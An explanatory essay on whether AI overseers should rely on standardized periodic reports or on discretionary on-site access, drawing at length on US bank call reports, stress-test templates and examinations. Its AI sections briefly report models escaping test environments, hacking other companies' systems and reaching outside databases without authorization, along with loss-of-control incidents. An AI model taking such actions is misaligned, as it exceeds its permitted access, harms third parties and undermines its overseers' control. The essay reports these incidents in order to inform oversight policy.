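# Standardized periodic reporting versus discretionary on-site access for AI oversight

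## Reports and inspections as two sources of supervisory information

Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can obtain non-public information and use judgment in acting on it. Governments supervise banks, nuclear plants and airlines, and several legislatures now want something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI models. A supervisor can learn about a firm mainly through standardized reports and discretionary access. A standardized report is a filing with the same questions, definitions and due dates for every firm in a class. Discretionary access is the right of a supervisor or appointed reviewer to choose which records, systems and people to examine, on site or remotely. US banking authorities have used both since the 1860s.

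Reports and inspections both exist because a firm knows more about itself than any government does. A bank's loan officers know which borrowers have stopped returning calls, and an AI developer's engineers know what the newest model did in last week's tests. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the dilemma this creates for policymakers, who may lock in ineffective rules if they write them too early but leave the public exposed if they wait. Better information eases that dilemma, but an agency has limited staff hours to gather it, whether through reports that put the same questions to every firm or inspections that let it ask one firm whatever seems relevant.

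### What separates the two methods

The standard American example of a standardized report is the Call Report, a quarterly statement of condition and income that every insured US bank files. Its instructions define each line, so "loans 90 days or more past due" means the same thing at a farm bank in Iowa as at a large bank in New York. The equivalent example of access is the examination, in which a supervisor reviews a bank's records, controls and managers, then issues ratings and findings. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* lists what bank supervisors may do, including reading internal risk assessments, interviewing employees at all levels and evaluating new products before they go to market.

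The most important difference between reports and inspections is when the questions are written. An agency writes the questions on a reporting form before seeing any answers and must then keep them for a while, while an examiner can decide what to ask next after hearing the last answer.

Narrative disclosure is an account in the firm's own words on a subject that the rule names. For example, a law might require every AI developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, but leave the content up to each developer. This is still a standardized report, but a much looser one than a report made up of fixed fields, which are entries with a set definition and format, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer. Two narratives on the same subject can be very hard to compare.

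Several other differences tend to get bundled in with this one, and they shouldn't be. Forms usually follow a calendar, but a law can also require a report within days of an accident. Examinations can come as a surprise, yet most bank examinations run on a known cycle. Publicity varies within each method as well. Anyone can look up most of a bank's Call Report, while the Federal Reserve keeps banks' filings on the FR Y-14 confidential. (The FR Y-14 is a set of data templates, some at the level of single loans, that feed the Fed's stress tests of large banks.)

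| Source of information | Questions | Timing | Where the work happens | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call Report | Fixed | Quarterly | Remote | Mostly public |
| FR Y-14 | Fixed | Monthly, quarterly or annual | Remote | Supervisor only |
| Bank examination | Open, within a standard outline | Usually every 12 or 18 months, with extra visits | On site and remote | Supervisor and bank |
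| AI incident report | Subjects named in law, answered largely in the firm's words | After an event | Remote | Mainly government |

Physical presence causes the most confusion, probably because it is the easiest feature to picture. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for independent examiners inside AI developers, cites the Pentagon, which stations contract-management staff inside weapons manufacturers' plants. But an on-site official who may read only what the company hands over has less discretionary access than a remote official with a login to the company's systems. Michael Bennett makes this point in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which treats physical residence as one possible feature of close supervision, separate from the right to information and from sustained attention to a single firm.

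### The trade-off

Standardized reports are cheap to repeat. Every bank computes its figures the same way, so an analyst can rank all of them in an afternoon and pick out the one whose bad loans have doubled, without visiting any of them. Supervisors call this off-site monitoring. Most of the cost is in designing the form and building the system that collects it. Suppose this setup costs D, collecting and reading one filing costs r, and examining one firm costs e. For N firms, reporting costs D + rN and examinations cost eN (leaving aside the cost of training examiners), so reporting is cheaper once N exceeds D/(e − r).

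Standardized reporting clearly saves resources when supervisors oversee many institutions, such as the more than four thousand insured banks in the United States. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) puts the number of frontier AI labs at roughly five, so the saving there could be small or nonexistent. Comparisons between labs would also be less useful, because five companies make a poor peer group and one outlier can shift the average substantially.

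Standardized reporting still protects against favoritism when there are only a few firms. An official who must send every company the same questions has little opportunity to go easy on one, and a company has little ground for complaining that the official singled it out. Standard definitions also let officials compare a firm with its own past, even if it is the only firm they supervise.

The weakness of a standardized form is that it collects only the information its designers thought to request. Suppose an AI form had lines for the amount of computing used in training, the location of the data centers and the security of the stored models. A developer could complete it truthfully and on time without disclosing that one of its models had broken into another company's computers during a test that quarter, because the form had no line for such incidents.

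Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on AI developers, on July 23, 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by August 24 one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill already listed "loss of control" among the events a developer must report. Such a broad category can cover events the drafters did not anticipate, but it lets the firm initially judge whether an event belongs in it.

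An examiner with discretionary access who heard about such a break-in could ask for the logs the same afternoon, and then ask to speak with the engineer who set up the test. But the examiner would need to know which logs to ask for. People with that knowledge can earn far more at the companies, which is why Wills treats recruitment as a condition of the approach and why Khan considers government review only as strong as its staffing and tools.

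Discretion also makes inspections inconsistent. One examiner may write up a practice that another allows at a rival firm, leaving both firms unsure what compliance requires. Worse, an examiner may gradually adopt the company's point of view. This is regulatory capture, and it doesn't require bribery. Years of friendly meetings and the prospect of a better-paid job at the company can be enough. Wills adds that supervisors who hold a company's secrets become a target for hackers. Confidential forms create the same problem, though probably a smaller one, because an agency can decide in advance how much sensitive material a form will collect.

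*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related choice between high-level principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, and specific rules. That choice concerns what firms must do, whereas reports and on-site access are ways of finding out what they have done. An agency could hold developers to a very broad principle and still gather information through a rigid questionnaire.

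Regulators can combine the two methods. Wills's proposal for AI starts with regular reports and adds further requests where something in them raises concern. The companion article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would give officials this kind of discretion only where no other form of regulation would work. Bennett goes further, arguing that standardized reports and periodic inspections alone cannot keep up with a complex, fast-moving, high-stakes industry. That claim is about industries in general, and banking is a good place to test it because it has a long record with both methods.

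### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models above a legal threshold, usually one of computing power. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they propose come before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They concede that the definition is too imprecise for a statute, and suggest a very large amount of computing as a first way to identify frontier models.

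Lawmakers are therefore interested in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act gives the bill's threshold as more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁶.

In training, the first stage, software adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Further rounds teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers do not choose each resulting ability, and Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous ones can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed. The other risk at this stage is theft, since anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

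Then the developer tests the model, often in a sealed-off software environment, for instance by checking whether it will help design a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests can miss problems, and they can also do harm directly. In a November 2026 press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Ziosi and colleagues likewise count unauthorized access to outside databases among the once-hypothetical risks that have now been documented.

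Internal deployment is a developer's use of its models, including unreleased ones, inside the company. Engineers have these models write code and run experiments, so a model may work close to the company's most valuable systems without the public knowing it exists. If it misbehaves there, outsiders depend on the company to tell them. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organizations in a letter to the Senate charging that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The signatories are campaigning for mandatory audits, so they have an incentive to state the charge strongly. Still, the lack of outside visibility they describe follows from the nature of internal use, regardless of how candid the companies are.

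Release means offering the model to the public through a chatbot, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or by publishing the weights for download. Users may then use the model in harmful ways that its safeguards fail to stop, and a developer cannot take back published weights. The risk can also grow after release as people find ways to make the same model more capable, so Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information appears.

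Real projects do not always follow this sequence. Staff may use a model while colleagues are still testing it, and training often continues after release. But if a report is due only at release, the government receives it after the model has been trained, tested and possibly used internally for months.

### The laws and proposals

Six legal texts account for much of the debate over reporting and access in AI. Their status in early December 2026 is as follows.

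- The 2024 Commerce proposal: the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from AI developers in September 2024 but never put them into effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.
- California's SB 53: in force since January 1, 2026, and the first US law on frontier AI, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.
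- New York's RAISE Act: signed in December 2025, with effect from January 1, 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315: signed on July 6, 2026, and the first state law to mandate independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*; it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the audit and safety-framework duties from January 1, 2028.
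- The EU AI Act: in force, with duties for providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025 and European Commission powers to enforce them since August 2026.
- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): a bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records as referred to two House committees on the day of its introduction; Trahan, a sponsor, issued a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

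AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) shows that the three state laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They lean toward disclosure partly for political reasons. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state and international rules through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

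The federal bill goes further on discretionary access. Its July version would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization, a licensed private body that assesses a developer's risk controls, and would give that body access to unredacted records at any time. The same version would have barred states from imposing new frontier-safety obligations on transparency, auditing or incident reporting. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4 that neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor its two new rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would override stronger state laws, and that the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

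## Fixed forms in banking: call reports and stress-test templates

About 4,500 US banks and savings associations file the Call Report, which gives totals for each institution, while only 35 companies file the far more detailed FR Y-14. Comparing these two standardized reports helps show how much a form can reveal and whether forms cost as little as people assume.

### From the ledger to the public file

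Three federal agencies collect the Call Report and jointly write the form through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide the state-chartered banks between them.

A bank prepares its call report from its general ledger, the master record of its accounts. FFIEC's *General Instructions* (2023) let each bank choose any reasonable cut-off time for the last day of the quarter, as long as it applies that time consistently. Some entries always come later, such as interest earned by the cut-off but not yet recorded. The bank reports these as if it had posted them before the cut-off, so that differences in bookkeeping speed don't make identical banks look different.

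Bank staff then sort the balances into the call report's schedules, which are tables grouped by topic. Schedule RC is the balance sheet and Schedule RI the income statement, and many of the other schedules break down a line from one of them. For example, a $400,000 loan to a farmer whose payment is 95 days late counts toward total loans on Schedule RC, farm loans on Schedule RC-C, and (if the bank still books interest on it) loans 90 days or more past due on Schedule RC-N. If a bank and its supervisor read the instructions for a line differently, the supervisor can impose its own reading and make the bank amend earlier reports.

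The call report comes in three versions. FFIEC 031, the longest, covers the biggest banks and those with foreign offices, and FFIEC 041 is mainly for mid-sized domestic banks. Most banks use FFIEC 051, a shorter option for small domestic banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income* (2025) explains that this version saves space by asking nine yes-or-no questions about complex or specialized activities. A bank has to give figures on an activity, usually about three, only if it answers "yes" to the question about it.

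Banks have 30 calendar days after the quarter ends to file their call reports, or 35 if they have more than one foreign office (with minor exceptions). The agencies grant no extensions. The deadline for the December 2026 report falls on a Saturday, according to a letter from the FDIC, OCC and Federal Reserve to bank chief executives, *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report) for Second Quarter 2026* (2026).

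Before a bank submits a call report, its filing software runs edit checks that the FFIEC publishes in advance. A validity edit tests something that must be true, such as whether the parts of a total add up to it. A quality edit flags figures that are possible but unusual, such as a loan category that has tripled since last quarter. A bank can file despite failing a quality edit if it attaches an explanation. These checks are good at catching typing errors but do little to catch a wrong figure that is consistent with the rest of the report. For example, if a bank classes a doubtful loan as sound, the software can't determine whether the borrower will pay.

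A bank's chief financial officer signs a declaration that its call report is correct, and at least three directors attest to it too (two at state banks outside the Federal Reserve System). The bank generally keeps the signed copy and its workpapers for three years, so an examiner who doubts a figure can trace it back to the ledger.

Most of the report then becomes public. One exception is the premium a bank pays for deposit insurance, which the agencies withhold because Board staff found that an outsider could use it to work out the bank's CAMELS rating. The premium depends partly on this rating, a confidential score that examiners give for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

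The FDIC adds up banks' Call Reports into industry totals. Its *Quarterly Banking Profile* for the last quarter of 2025 put unrealized losses on banks' available-for-sale securities at $98.7 billion. According to a footnote, this figure excludes certain gains and losses in another part of the accounts because the FDIC cannot derive them from Call Reports, even though it helps write the form.

### Comparing a bank with its peers

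Every bank follows the same definitions, so one formula works for all of them. Uninsured deposits are one example. Customers with more money in a bank than federal insurance covers have good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. Banks with at least $1 billion in assets estimate their uninsured deposits in Memorandum item 2 of Schedule RC-O, and total deposits are in item 13 of Schedule RC. The two banks below are invented and have no foreign offices.

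| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Total deposits (RC, item 13) | $8.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Uninsured deposits (RC-O, Memorandum item 2) | $2.4 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Uninsured share | 2.4 / 8.0 = 30% | 10.2 / 12.0 = 85% |

If half the uninsured money left in a panic, Bank A would lose 15% of its deposits and Bank B would lose 42.5%. But neither field identifies the depositors. Bank B's $10.2 billion might belong to thousands of unrelated businesses, or to a few hundred in one industry whose owners all know each other, and the second group is much more likely to withdraw together.

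The agencies do this kind of arithmetic in bulk in the Uniform Bank Performance Report (UBPR), which takes much of its data from the Call Report. For each bank, it lists many ratios alongside the averages for a peer group of similar banks and the bank's percentile ranks. A rank of 97 on a ratio means that about 97% of the peers have a lower figure. Banks also use the comparisons, and the examples in the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Request for Information* (2025) suggest that their purposes may include setting executives' pay.

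The usefulness of a peer ratio depends on the peer group. An uninsured share of 85% would stand out among small-town lenders but might look ordinary among banks that serve large companies. And if a whole peer group takes up the same risky business, every bank in it can still be near the average.

### Turning fields into a warning

Between examinations, the agencies use Call Report data to monitor banks off site each quarter. This helps them decide whether a low-risk bank can wait the full 18 months for its next examination or whether examiners should visit early.

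One tool for such decisions is an early-warning model, which combines several ratios into one probability. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve both built these models in the 1990s. The FDIC's model, SCOR, estimated the chance that a sound bank would get a worse rating at its next examination. The Federal Reserve's, SEER, included a model of bank failure.

To build one, statisticians take old Call Reports and record what happened to each bank afterward, say within two years. Then they look for the weights that would best have separated the banks that failed from those that survived. A common version is the logistic model:

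z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are ratios from the form, a and the b's are the estimated weights, and p is the probability of failure. The second line converts any value of z into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the fitted equation (with made-up weights) is z = −2 − 0.3 × capital ratio + 0.6 × share of loans past due, both in percent. A bank with 10% capital and 1% of loans past due gets z = −4.4, or a failure probability of about 1.2%. A bank with 7% capital and 6% past due gets z = −0.5, or about 38%. To predict a rating downgrade instead of failure, statisticians fit the weights to downgrades and use the same arithmetic.

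Failures are rare, so even a good model produces mostly false alarms. If 40 of 4,500 banks were heading for serious trouble, a model that flagged 80% of those and 5% of the healthy ones would flag 32 troubled banks and 223 healthy ones. That list of 255 banks would still be very helpful to an agency deciding where to send its examiners first, but it would be a terrible basis for closing a bank.

A more serious limitation is that the model's weights come from past failures. If banks in the sample failed mostly because borrowers stopped paying, the model will put a lot of weight on late payments and very little on a danger that hadn't yet caused a bank to fail. It also can't use information that the form has no field for.

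### The FR Y-14: down to the single loan

The FR Y-14 addresses part of this problem by collecting far more detail from far fewer firms. It covers holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets. It consists of an annual, a quarterly and a monthly report, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing Reports*.

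The annual FR Y-14A, due on April 5, contains the company's own projections of its income, losses and capital under several economic scenarios. Companies must also describe, in narrative form, the methods behind their projections. The quarterly FR Y-14Q covers loans, securities, trading positions and revenue, and most of it is due 47 days after the quarter ends (52 days for the December quarter). Its corporate schedule has more than 90 numbered fields for each loan, including the type of security behind it and the market value of the collateral.

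The monthly FR Y-14M covers each first mortgage, home equity loan and credit card account individually. Companies file it by the 30th of the following month. It includes an address schedule, which lets the Federal Reserve match two loans on the same house. Suppose a family owes $250,000 on a first mortgage and $40,000 on a second, and the house sells for $240,000 after a default. Ignoring legal costs, the first lender loses $10,000, or 4% of its loan, and the second loses all $40,000. If the form gave only the total for each type of mortgage, the Federal Reserve could not tell how many second loans were in this position.

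Terms are harder to define precisely at this level of detail. In the Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice of changes to the FR Y-14, the Board wrote that it had 89 outstanding questions from filers about the instructions and had since answered 76. A company that gets no answer must report according to its best understanding. Two companies may therefore fill in the same field differently, which makes their reports harder to compare and weakens the main advantage of a standard form.

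### One scenario and one set of models

The purpose of all this detail is the annual stress test. The Board writes a hypothetical recession, in which, for instance, unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by a third. Its staff then run the Board's own models on the data from each company. The companies project their results under the Board's scenarios as well, but the official loss estimates come from the Board's models, so an optimistic bank can't lower its estimated losses by choosing a friendlier model. (It may still have some influence over the data that go in.)

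For many loans the core calculation is

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default.

Loss given default is the fraction of the debt the lender fails to recover, and exposure is the amount the borrower owes when it defaults. Two banks might each have $10 billion in corporate loans and no late payments. In a normal year, with a 1% chance of default and a 40% loss on defaulted loans, each bank would expect to lose 0.01 × 0.40 × $10 billion = $40 million.

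In the recession scenario, Bank A's borrowers have little debt and good collateral, so the model projects a 4% chance of default and a 45% loss on loans that default, for a total loss of $180 million. Bank B lends to heavily indebted companies with weak collateral, so its figures are 9% and 60%, for a total loss of $540 million. The two loan books could look almost identical on the Call Report. The difference shows up only because the FR Y-14Q has fields for the borrower's finances and the collateral.

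Staff add up such losses across the whole company, include trading losses, and subtract the total from the revenue the company would still earn to project its capital ratio through the recession. If that ratio fell from 12% to 9%, and planned dividends would use up another half a percentage point, the company would need a stress capital buffer of about 3.5% on top of the ordinary minimum. The buffer can't go below 2.5%.

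Treating every company alike makes the results comparable, but a flaw in one of the Board's models then affects all 35 companies at once. A company can also pass a test based on one recession and still be vulnerable to a different shock. The Board proposed collecting data on additional "exploratory" market shocks, but dropped the requirement in the May 2026 notice, partly because of the work involved.

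### Are the forms cheap?

US agencies have to estimate how many hours their forms take to complete. *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2025) gives the average hours for each version of the Call Report, and the Federal Reserve's supporting statement gives them for the parts of the FR Y-14.

| Form | Hours per filing | Hours per filer per year |
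|---|---|---|
| FFIEC 051 | 35 | 140 |
| FFIEC 041 | 56 | 222 |
| FFIEC 031 | 86 | 345 |
| FR Y-14 | 1,373 annual, 1,865 quarterly, 1,049 monthly | about 21,800 |

A small bank spends about three and a half working weeks a year on its Call Reports, while a company that files the FR Y-14 needs the equivalent of eleven full-time employees for that form. The 35 FR Y-14 filers together spend about 762,000 hours a year, slightly more than the 726,000 hours that all 4,476 Call Report filers spend on theirs.

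The Federal Reserve values this time at about $72 an hour, a blended wage for clerks, managers, lawyers and executives. At that rate, the FR Y-14 costs about $55 million a year, or $1.6 million per company. The Call Report would cost about $52 million in total, but less than $12,000 for the average bank.

So "low cost" describes the Call Report well, but not the FR Y-14. Both are standardized, and the FR Y-14 costs more mostly because it requires more detail and more frequent filing. Relative to their size, though, small banks may pay more. A bank with $200 million in assets that spends $10,000 a year on the short form pays roughly three times as much per dollar of assets as a $100 billion company that spends $1.6 million on the FR Y-14.

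The government's own share of the cost is small. The Federal Reserve estimates that it spends about $2.2 million a year to collect and process the Call Reports of the 709 banks it supervises, or roughly $760 per filing. The per-filing figure is a rough value for most of r in the cost formula D + rN, though it probably leaves out much of the time analysts spend studying the results.

These figures are averages estimated by the agencies that want the data, not measurements. The Call Report estimates exclude ordinary record-keeping because the agencies reason that banks would do it anyway. The FR Y-14 averages also don't show the time needed to start reporting. The Federal Reserve allows 7,200 hours for a new filer to build its systems, and another 4,800 if the company must formally attest to its data. Eight companies currently attest, at an estimated 2,560 hours a year each.

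Banks disagree about how burdensome the Call Report is. FinPro (2026), a consultancy, wrote to the FDIC that most respondents it spoke to already had systems for producing the report and did not consider it a large burden. The ICBA (2026), which lobbies for community banks, wants those banks to file only a few basic schedules in the first and third quarters. Both have something at stake, but they may agree on why the short form disappointed people. The lines removed to create it had not applied to most community banks, according to an earlier ICBA guide that FinPro quotes, so deleting them saved those banks hardly any work.

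Cutting useful lines could also make more examination necessary. The three agencies argued this in their request for information, on the grounds that detailed data can reveal bad trends that ordinary financial statements hide. They have an interest in keeping their data and gave no figures for the trade-off, but the argument is plausible because an examiner who arrives without recent data will have to spend part of the visit collecting it.

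The overall burden of the FR Y-14 has fallen. The Federal Reserve (2016) estimated it at 928,387 hours a year, about a fifth more than the recent figure, when companies with as little as $50 billion in assets had to file. The changes in the May 2026 notice increase the burden slightly, by 12,989 hours. That is 371 hours per company, more than a bank spends in a year on the longest version of the Call Report.

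### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The largest changes concern lending to nondepository financial institutions, such as private credit funds and nonbank mortgage companies. When a bank lends to these firms, its risk depends on loans that others made. Banks with at least $10 billion in assets now report this lending in five categories on the Call Report. The corporate loan schedule of the FR Y-14Q added a similar breakdown of holding companies' lending in March 2026.

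The Board decided that five categories were too coarse for stress testing. Starting with the December 31, 2026 data, companies will also report a more detailed type for each such borrower and figures from its accounts. For corporate loans generally, they will name any financial sponsor, such as a private equity firm, that owns at least 25% of the borrower and controls it. The Board proposed most of this in June 2024 and hoped to start that September.

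Another new field records whether a borrower has broken a financial covenant, which is a promise in the loan contract such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. The Board wants this because borrowers often break covenants well before they miss a payment. It had proposed covering all covenants but limited the field to financial ones after a commenter objected that violations of the others were hard to define. Failure to keep good records, for example, may also be a warning sign, but deciding whether a borrower's records are good enough takes judgment.

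Companies can leave a field blank if they don't have the information. The Board said that supervisors would follow up with a company that omitted something pertinent, and that it could request more data from smaller firms if necessary. Even the most detailed form in US banking therefore relies on supervisors with the authority to ask follow-up questions.

Other recent changes were smaller. Since December 2025, banks have had to report loans modified for struggling borrowers only if the modification was made in the previous 12 months, which matches ordinary accounting rules. In June 2026, the agencies added two lines on leverage buffers to FFIEC 031 for banks that belong to the largest global groups. They estimated that the new lines would add 0.13 hours, or about eight minutes, to the average FFIEC 031 filing.

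Larger cuts to the Call Report may follow. In December 2025 the agencies asked whether to let banks well above $5 billion in assets use the short form, and which lines the agencies could drop or collect less often. The ABA, a trade group for banks, supported reducing unnecessary burden while preserving safety-and-soundness information. In July 2026 the agencies told banks they planned to propose revisions, drawing on the comments they received and on a full review that the law requires in 2027. The Federal Reserve (2026) posted new draft forms for the FR Y-14 on October 2 and an initial notice on the Call Report on October 27.

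The Board has also opened the models that process FR Y-14 data to public review. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* extended the comment period on a November 2025 proposal covering the models and changes to them for the 2026 test. Outside experts can now find errors that would otherwise affect every company. But banks can also study the models, and may rearrange their balance sheets to reduce projected losses without becoming much safer. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, a trade summary, Governor Michael Barr dissented when the Board extended the existing capital buffers, arguing that public comment on the models makes the framework stagnate and leaves buffers at outdated levels.

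## What bank examiners learn on site and what it changes

An examiner can check whether a bank has classed a doubtful loan as sound by opening the loan file and, if doubts remain, questioning the loan officer, which filing software cannot do. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) puts the federal agencies' spending on supervision and related work at more than $2 billion a year around 2010, with over 10,000 staff. That is many times what banks spend on their Call Reports. Whether examinations are worth the extra cost depends on how much examiners learn that the forms miss, and on whether banks change their behavior as a result.

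### The steps of an examination

Examiners start by reading the bank's recent Call Reports, the results of the off-site models and the last examination report, then decide where to look. *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) reports that the agencies also use this analysis to assign their most experienced examiners to troubled banks.

A bank's filings might show that its loans to property developers have doubled in two years, with almost no late payments. The bank may be good at picking borrowers, or the loans may be too new to have gone bad. Developers often pay interest out of the loan during construction, so a failing project can look healthy for a long time. Examiners can't tell from the filings which explanation is right, so they make it one of the main questions for the visit.

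The examiners then write to the bank to announce the examination and ask for documents. Here the request list would probably include every developer loan with the bank's own risk grade, the lending policy, the minutes of the committee that approved the loans and the latest internal audit. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the team also writes a memo setting out the examination's aims, the questions it should answer and the work needed to answer them.

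Next, the examiners take a sample of loan files. For each loan, they read the borrower's accounts, the property appraisal and the payment history, and decide whether they agree with the bank's grade. If the bank has misgraded 5% of its loans, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). But if only one of the bank's 1,000 developer loans is disastrous, a random sample of 60 of those loans has only a 6% chance of including it. So examiners usually choose many of the files themselves, favoring large loans, new products and borrowers they already have reason to worry about.

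Examiners also interview bank staff while the file review is under way. New York Fed supervisors often ask several people at a bank the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. They also ask open questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A manager who approved the developer loans after a long argument about vacancy rates will answer very differently from one who approved them because a competitor was making similar loans.

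At the end of the examination, the examiners discuss their findings with senior management and sometimes the board. They rate each part of CAMELS, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (needs immediate attention). The agency then sends a letter or report explaining the ratings and what the bank has to fix. A poor rating can also block mergers and new branches.

Federal Reserve examiners' most common type of finding is a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must correct within a reasonable period. A "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent. Both are confidential. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, supervisors can escalate to a written agreement, a cease-and-desist order or a fine. The Federal Reserve publishes most of these actions.

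The bank usually draws up a plan to correct each finding, and supervisors check whether it has done so, sometimes through a further examination. Examiners may find a problem within days, but the bank may still not have fixed it two years later. From January 2011 to November 2014, the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed received about 1,340 matters requiring attention, 160 matters requiring immediate attention and only about 20 formal enforcement actions. By the end of that period, supervisors had closed roughly half of the ordinary matters, after an average of 1.4 years. The rest had been open for an average of 1.7 years.

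### Permanent teams at the largest banks

The largest banking firms have a team of examiners assigned to them all year, while small banks see theirs only occasionally. In 2014, the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms had 8 to 21 members, with an average of 12. An average of about nine more specialists in particular risks also worked on each firm.

These teams can request any report or data the firm produces. They also regularly receive many internal reports and can log in to the firm's reporting systems. Eisenbach and colleagues say the teams are particularly interested in reports written for senior managers and the board, since these show what decision-makers knew. The teams have far too much material to read closely, so reviewers of the regular reports mostly look for changes.

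In 2014, formal examinations of single firms took up only about 13% of the time staff spent on the largest firms. Another 11% went to less formal inquiries into a specific issue, which the teams often prefer because they can start them faster. Programs that compare many firms, such as reviews built around stress tests, took up 16%. The remaining 60% went to routine monitoring and other work, some of it not supervisory. These shares are approximate because staff classified their own hours.

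By 2014 the teams were also spending only about 55% of their hours on site, down from about 90% over the previous ten years. Remote access to the firms' systems had improved, and the New York Fed was moving its teams back to its own offices, partly so they could share information and partly to protect their independence. They kept the right to ask for whatever they wanted.

Eisenbach and colleagues, who work for the New York Fed, set out to describe its supervision without assessing whether it works. Judging its effectiveness requires studies that compare examiners' judgments, or the behavior of the banks they examine, with some benchmark.

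### How quickly examiners' knowledge goes stale

Cole and Gunther tested examination ratings against an off-site model based on seven Call Report ratios. They fitted the model to ratios from the end of 1985 and the bank failures that followed. They then applied it to ratios from the end of 1987 and checked its predictions against the failures between April 1988 and March 1990. Of the 9,880 banks in the sample, 244 failed.

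The study compared examination ratings with the model by ranking the banks from worst to best on each and counting how many of the failures fell in the worst tenth of each list. It started with the banks that had the most recent ratings and gradually added banks with older ones.

| Date of the data behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
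| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third or fourth quarter | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any time in 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Fresh ratings did about as well as the model, but ratings more than two quarters old did clearly worse. Among the 2,008 banks with ratings based on data from 1986 or earlier, the ratings caught 59% of the failures and the model caught 95%.

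The test is somewhat unfair to examiners, though the result looks terrible for them because they had access to everything in the model and much more. The agencies never designed the ratings to predict failure, and when supervisors turn around a bank they have rated 5, the test counts the rating as a mistake. The model also benefits from the examiners' work. Examiners make banks record losses, which show up in the next Call Report, so some of the model's 1987 data probably reflected what an examiner had found a few months earlier.

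Cole and Gunther also note that a model like theirs needs data on 50 to 100 bank failures. They think examiners are more likely than the model to catch a new kind of problem. That seems right, but a test based on one wave of failures can't show it.

Hirtle and Lopez (1999) asked whether an old rating adds anything to a model, which is a more useful question for an agency that already has one. Using ratings from 1989 to 1995, they built one model from balance-sheet data alone and another that also included the bank's previous rating and how old that rating was. They then checked which model better predicted the rating at the bank's next examination (method explained in Lopez 1999, *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?*).

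The previous rating helped predict the new one for 6 to 7 quarters in 1990 and 1991, when many banks were in trouble, and for 10 to 12 quarters later. For banks already rated 3 or worse, it stopped helping after 3 to 6 quarters. This is consistent with Cole and Gunther, because an old rating can be a worse guide than the latest Call Report and still contain information the Call Report lacks. However, Hirtle and Lopez judged old ratings by how well they predicted new ones, and examiners usually read the last report before they write the next, so part of the match may come from examiners repeating each other.

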